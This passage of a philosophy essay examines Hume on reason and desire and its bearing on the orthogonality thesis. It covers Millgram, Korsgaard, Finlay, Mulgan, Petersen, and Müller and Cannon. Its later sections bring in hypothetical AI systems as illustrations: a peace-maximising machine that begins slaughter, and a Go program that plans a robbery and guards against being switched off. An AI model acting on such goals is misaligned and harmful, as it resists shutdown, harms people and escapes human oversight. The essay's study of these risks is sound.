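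### Whether Hume's reason is skill with means

Bostrom and Russell both define intelligence, roughly, as skill at achieving goals. Many people think Hume defined rationality in the same way. According to a view now common in economics and decision theory, acting rationally is simply satisfying one's desires as efficiently as possible. Adrian Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, traced this view to Book 2 of the *Treatise*, but added that many Hume scholars had recently tried to show that it was not Hume's.

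Hume's example of the lesser good is awkward for anyone who thinks the passage supports the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a woman knows that an evening of study would do her more good than a film, but goes to the film anyway. Hume says her preference is not contrary to reason. Whether she has been instrumentally irrational depends on what "greater good" means. If it means what she wants more, she has failed to take the means to her own end, and Hume has excused her. Stephen Finlay writes in *Against All Reason?* (2023) that Jean Hampton read the example in much this way, and so found Hume contradicting himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. Finlay thinks this reading is uncharitable. Hume says the person has "a more ardent affection" for the lesser good, so the greater good may only be what would benefit her more. In that case she is doing what she most wants,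 and a machine that acted on the same desires would count as working properly.

Millgram argues on other grounds that Hume was not an instrumentalist, because Hume recognised no practical reasoning at all. Instrumentalists accept only one kind, reasoning about means to ends. If Hume's arguments show that reasoning alone moves nobody and that a passion cannot be false, they rule out reasoning about means as well as every other kind.

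In Millgram's example, a man wants a persimmon and works out that he can get one by fetching it from the top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desires, yet he forms no desire to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call him irrational, but on Millgram's reading, Hume would say he has made no mistake. People who want an end usually come to want the means, but that is because of how they happen to be built, not because reason requires it. Millgram thinks this reading also better fits Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, since a slave who brings back information does not tell his master what to do with it.

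Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, found three different models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise*, including this one, but could hardly believe that Hume took it seriously. *Hume and practical reason* argues that the sceptical reading starts from Kantian assumptions about what practical reason must do, and that Hume did have a theory of practical reason, in which people articulate and evaluate character traits and moral values in their life together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreters disagree about whether Hume was an instrumentalist or a sceptic, but on either reading he denied that reason can evaluate people's ends. The scratched-finger sentence is therefore consistent with both of those readings.

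Hume's supporting argument may be harder to reuse. Millgram traces it to Hume's theory that ideas are like mental pictures. In that theory, a belief differs from something merely imagined by its vivacity, which is rather like the brightness of a picture. Making a belief brighter or dimmer doesn't turn it into a desire, so Hume had to say that desires are not pictures of anything and so can't be false. Millgram concludes that philosophers who reject the theory of ideas cannot borrow the argument. He also suggests that Hume changed his mind. An appendix to the *Treatise* withdraws the claim that vivacity is the only way two ideas of the same object can differ, and the later *Enquiry* has an argument about ultimate ends that sounds much more like instrumentalism.

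*Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) agrees with Millgram that Hume's arguments rule out every kind of practical reason, but holds that those arguments can be rebuilt from assumptions that modern instrumentalists accept. If that is right, the rebuilt arguments would count against the one rule instrumentalists want to keep.

### What Korsgaard's argument threatens

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Christine Korsgaard attacks a position that many people attribute to Hume, that reason requires people to take the means to their ends but doesn't require any particular ends. She argues that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends that everyone is required to have. If she is right, anyone who holds the position must either accept some required ends, as she does, or give up the requirement about means.

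Finlay gives up the requirement. He thinks that people must be able to disobey a genuine command of reason, and that nobody could intelligibly challenge its authority. He argues that no version of the rule about means passes both tests. Suppose a man's goal is to give his wife a sapphire ring, and he can get one only by stealing it. The simple rule would require him to steal it, while a better rule would require him to steal it or give up the goal. But if the better rule covers everything people desire or value, it still requires too much. Someone may value world peace and believe that only slaughtering half the world's population could bring it about. It is unreasonable to demand that this person either start killing or stop valuing peace.

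If Korsgaard is right that reason requires some ends, reason may also condemn a preference for the world's destruction, which would undermine Hume's scratched-finger sentence. The orthogonality thesis is less vulnerable to this objection because it relies on a measure of skill rather than a rule about which ends to pursue. A homing pigeon, for example, is good at getting home whether or not anything requires it to go there.

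Writers on AI can define intelligence as skill with means without settling what Hume thought, but they can't assume that he meant the same thing by "reason". Korsgaard describes a being who can work out the means to her ends but feels no motivation to take them. On Millgram's reading, Hume would find no fault in her reason. But she would do very badly by the standard Russell uses for machines, which is whether an agent's actions are likely to get it what it wants.

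Finlay's example also shows that a machine's final goal may be unlike a human value. A person can value peace for a lifetime without ever considering killing for it, but a machine that maximises only a score for peace would begin the slaughter as soon as it calculated that the plan would work.

### Would intelligent minds come to agree?

Korsgaard's argument concerns what reason requires. Some Kantians and moral realists also predict that sufficiently rational minds will come to want the same things. In *What might superintelligences value?*, a short essay published by Oxford University Press, the philosopher Tim Mulgan presents Hume's view as the one adopted in the popular debate about superintelligence. He writes that Kantians think some things are worth wanting and others are not, that gaining knowledge should change people's desires, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately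 converge.

The "should" and the "will" in this summary are different claims. Even if everyone ought to want the same things, it does not follow that every clever agent will, so a Kantian needs a further premise to connect the two, just as a Humean does. Mulgan partly allows for this, since he accepts that a "myopic machine" could be extremely efficient at getting what it wants without the rational sophistication that Kantians have in mind. One such machine with a strange goal would be enough to show that intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, does not always lead agents to the same goals.

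Mulgan thinks the dispute still matters for anyone who wants to build a machine that is reliably friendly to people. In his view, such a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and feelings, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kant was right, its values would then converge with those of other rational agents, which might not be good for humans. In seeking knowledge, it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which people do not matter. Trying to make a machine friendly could therefore be worse than not trying.

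Mulgan's argument depends on the claim that only a machine that understands people from the inside could reliably help them, and he does not defend this claim at length. A vet can look after a lizard with little idea of what it is like to be one. But his conclusion is a useful warning to people who reject the thesis because they find it frightening. Even if all superintelligent minds ended up with the same values, those values could be bad for humanity.

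A reader commenting on the essay thought it got both philosophers wrong. The reader argued that Hume never said facts can't change desires; someone who wants to drink a glass of gin, for example, will stop wanting to on learning that it is gasoline. The reader also said that Kant's basic moral principle is formal, so it doesn't direct anyone to a particular end. The point about Hume is fair, but it concerns a desire for a means, since the person no longer wants to drink what is in the glass but still wants gin.

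Moral realists have another argument for convergence. A machine that could take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, including truths that nobody can observe. If general intelligence can discover those, it should be able to discover moral truths too. Humans have reasoned their way past some of the disgust that evolution gave them, and a machine might likewise reason its way past a goal it acquired in training. Realists can add that imagining a brilliant paperclip maker proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant astronomer who believes the Earth is flat, and nobody expects a superintelligent machine to believe that.

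The orthogonality thesis is only about what could exist, not what people should expect. A realist who grants that the flat-Earth astronomer is possible, but thinks such people are rare, has not contradicted it. The argument is a stronger objection to treating the thesis as a forecast, but it still assumes that reasoning leads minds with very different starting points to the same values. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of values, but many different sets may be consistent. The argument also assumes that a machine that learned the moral truth would act on it, which repeats the motivating-belief objection.

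Hume's claim is more vulnerable to moral realism than the orthogonality thesis is. If reason can discover moral truths, and if anyone who rejects them is irrational, then preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger may be contrary to reason. The realist needs both premises, since someone could discover that the preference is wicked even if it is not irrational.

### Machines that have to learn their final goals

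The arguments so far have mostly favoured the thesis because a machine's goal seems separate from its reasoning. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) doubts that the two can stay separate when the goal is at all complicated. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into more clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

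He then raises a difficulty he calls "Hume's dilemma", citing the section of the *Treatise* that contains the scratched-finger passage. Learning something requires a standard for getting it right. If the machine corrects its final goal by some further standard, meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Either way, it seems nobody can learn a final goal.

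But people apparently do. Petersen mentions Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warm company more than money and seems better for it. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness and only found a better means to it, happiness is such a vague goal that working out what it consists in is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal. Petersen suggests that people make their goals more definite by looking for coherence among all their goals and beliefs, treating none of them as beyond question. He thinks coherence can guide this process but is too formal to be a goal itself.

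Petersen does not think coherence is enough to make an agent good. Against Korsgaard, the philosopher Allan Gibbard had described a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. So Petersen adds some beliefs he thinks any superintelligence would have. Software can copy and divide itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. It would also see itself as carrying on the goals of its designers, who had in turn taken up goals from others. Even a superintelligence built by a vengeful scientist would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals with its own, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

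The move from descendants to designers is the least convincing part of Petersen's argument, and he says it is his own addition to Bostrom's ideas. A machine has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they can help achieve its present goals, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors' goals. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it leads to children, yet many use contraception without feeling they have misunderstood their own goals.

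Petersen could reply that a machine still unsure of its goal has to look for evidence somewhere, and that its designers' intentions are the obvious place. That is true of a machine built to treat those intentions as evidence, like the one Russell proposes. But then its designers have given it a standard, and according to the first half of Hume's dilemma, meeting that standard is its final goal.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also accepted that his argument fails for a machine with a simple goal that engineers can specify exactly, such as making clips of a given alloy, shape and size. He therefore disputes how likely dangerous goals are, but doesn't refute the thesis as a claim about what is possible. His account of coherence is a bigger challenge to Hume, because it gives reason a role beyond finding means. Still,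 if there are no rational grounds to fault a coherent Caligula, there may be none to fault a man who has arranged his whole life around one finger.

### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that skill with means can serve any goal, but they doubt that this kind of skill is what makes AI frightening. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reconstructs the usual argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the first premise is true if "intelligence" means general intelligence like that of humans, only greater, and the second is true if it means instrumental intelligence, or skill with means. On this reading, the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between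 the premises.

They then try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the thesis looks doubtful to them, because humans can reflect on their goals, change them and act on the change. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. A program that plays Go better than any human has no information about anything beyond the board, and it would have to reason about the wider world before it could threaten anyone.

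Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. It can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and it can notice that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But they say defenders of the usual argument have to suppose that it can never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to draw the line there.

But the thesis is consistent with the program having this thought. The program could know everything that moral philosophers have written about the value of board games and still choose whatever makes a win more likely. It acts on the thought about being turned off because that thought is relevant to winning. The thought about more important things won't change what the program does unless it is also relevant to winning or something in the program's design turns it into a motive.

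Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The general needs a wider intelligence than the soldier, but she gives up the battle for the sake of the war, so she is still choosing means. She would be reflecting on her final goal if she asked whether the war was worth winning. As Müller and Cannon say, some people do ask such questions and act on the answers, which shows that intelligence and reflection on goals can go together. To refute the thesis, they would have to show that great intelligence can't exist without such reflection.

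They consider two ways of repairing the argument. One is to add that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They had already included this idea in their first explanation of the thesis, writing that "any goal is as good as any other". But Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent could have, not how good they are. A moral realist can think that counting sand forever is worthless and that a machine might still do it. Hume did not think all preferences were equally good either.

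The other repair is to suppose that a machine might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it, for Humean or other reasons. Müller and Cannon reply that this needs its own defence, and they ask whether an AI with no motivation at all would be dangerous. It probably would not, but a machine can lack moral motivation and still have plenty of other motivation, like their Go program, which has the goal of winning.

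Müller and Cannon's criticism has more force against people who treat the thesis as most of the case for AI risk. To show a serious danger, one has to argue that engineers might build a machine that is skilful enough to escape human control and never gives up a harmful goal. Neither Hume's passage nor the thesis establishes how likely that is. Müller and Cannon themselves think highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.
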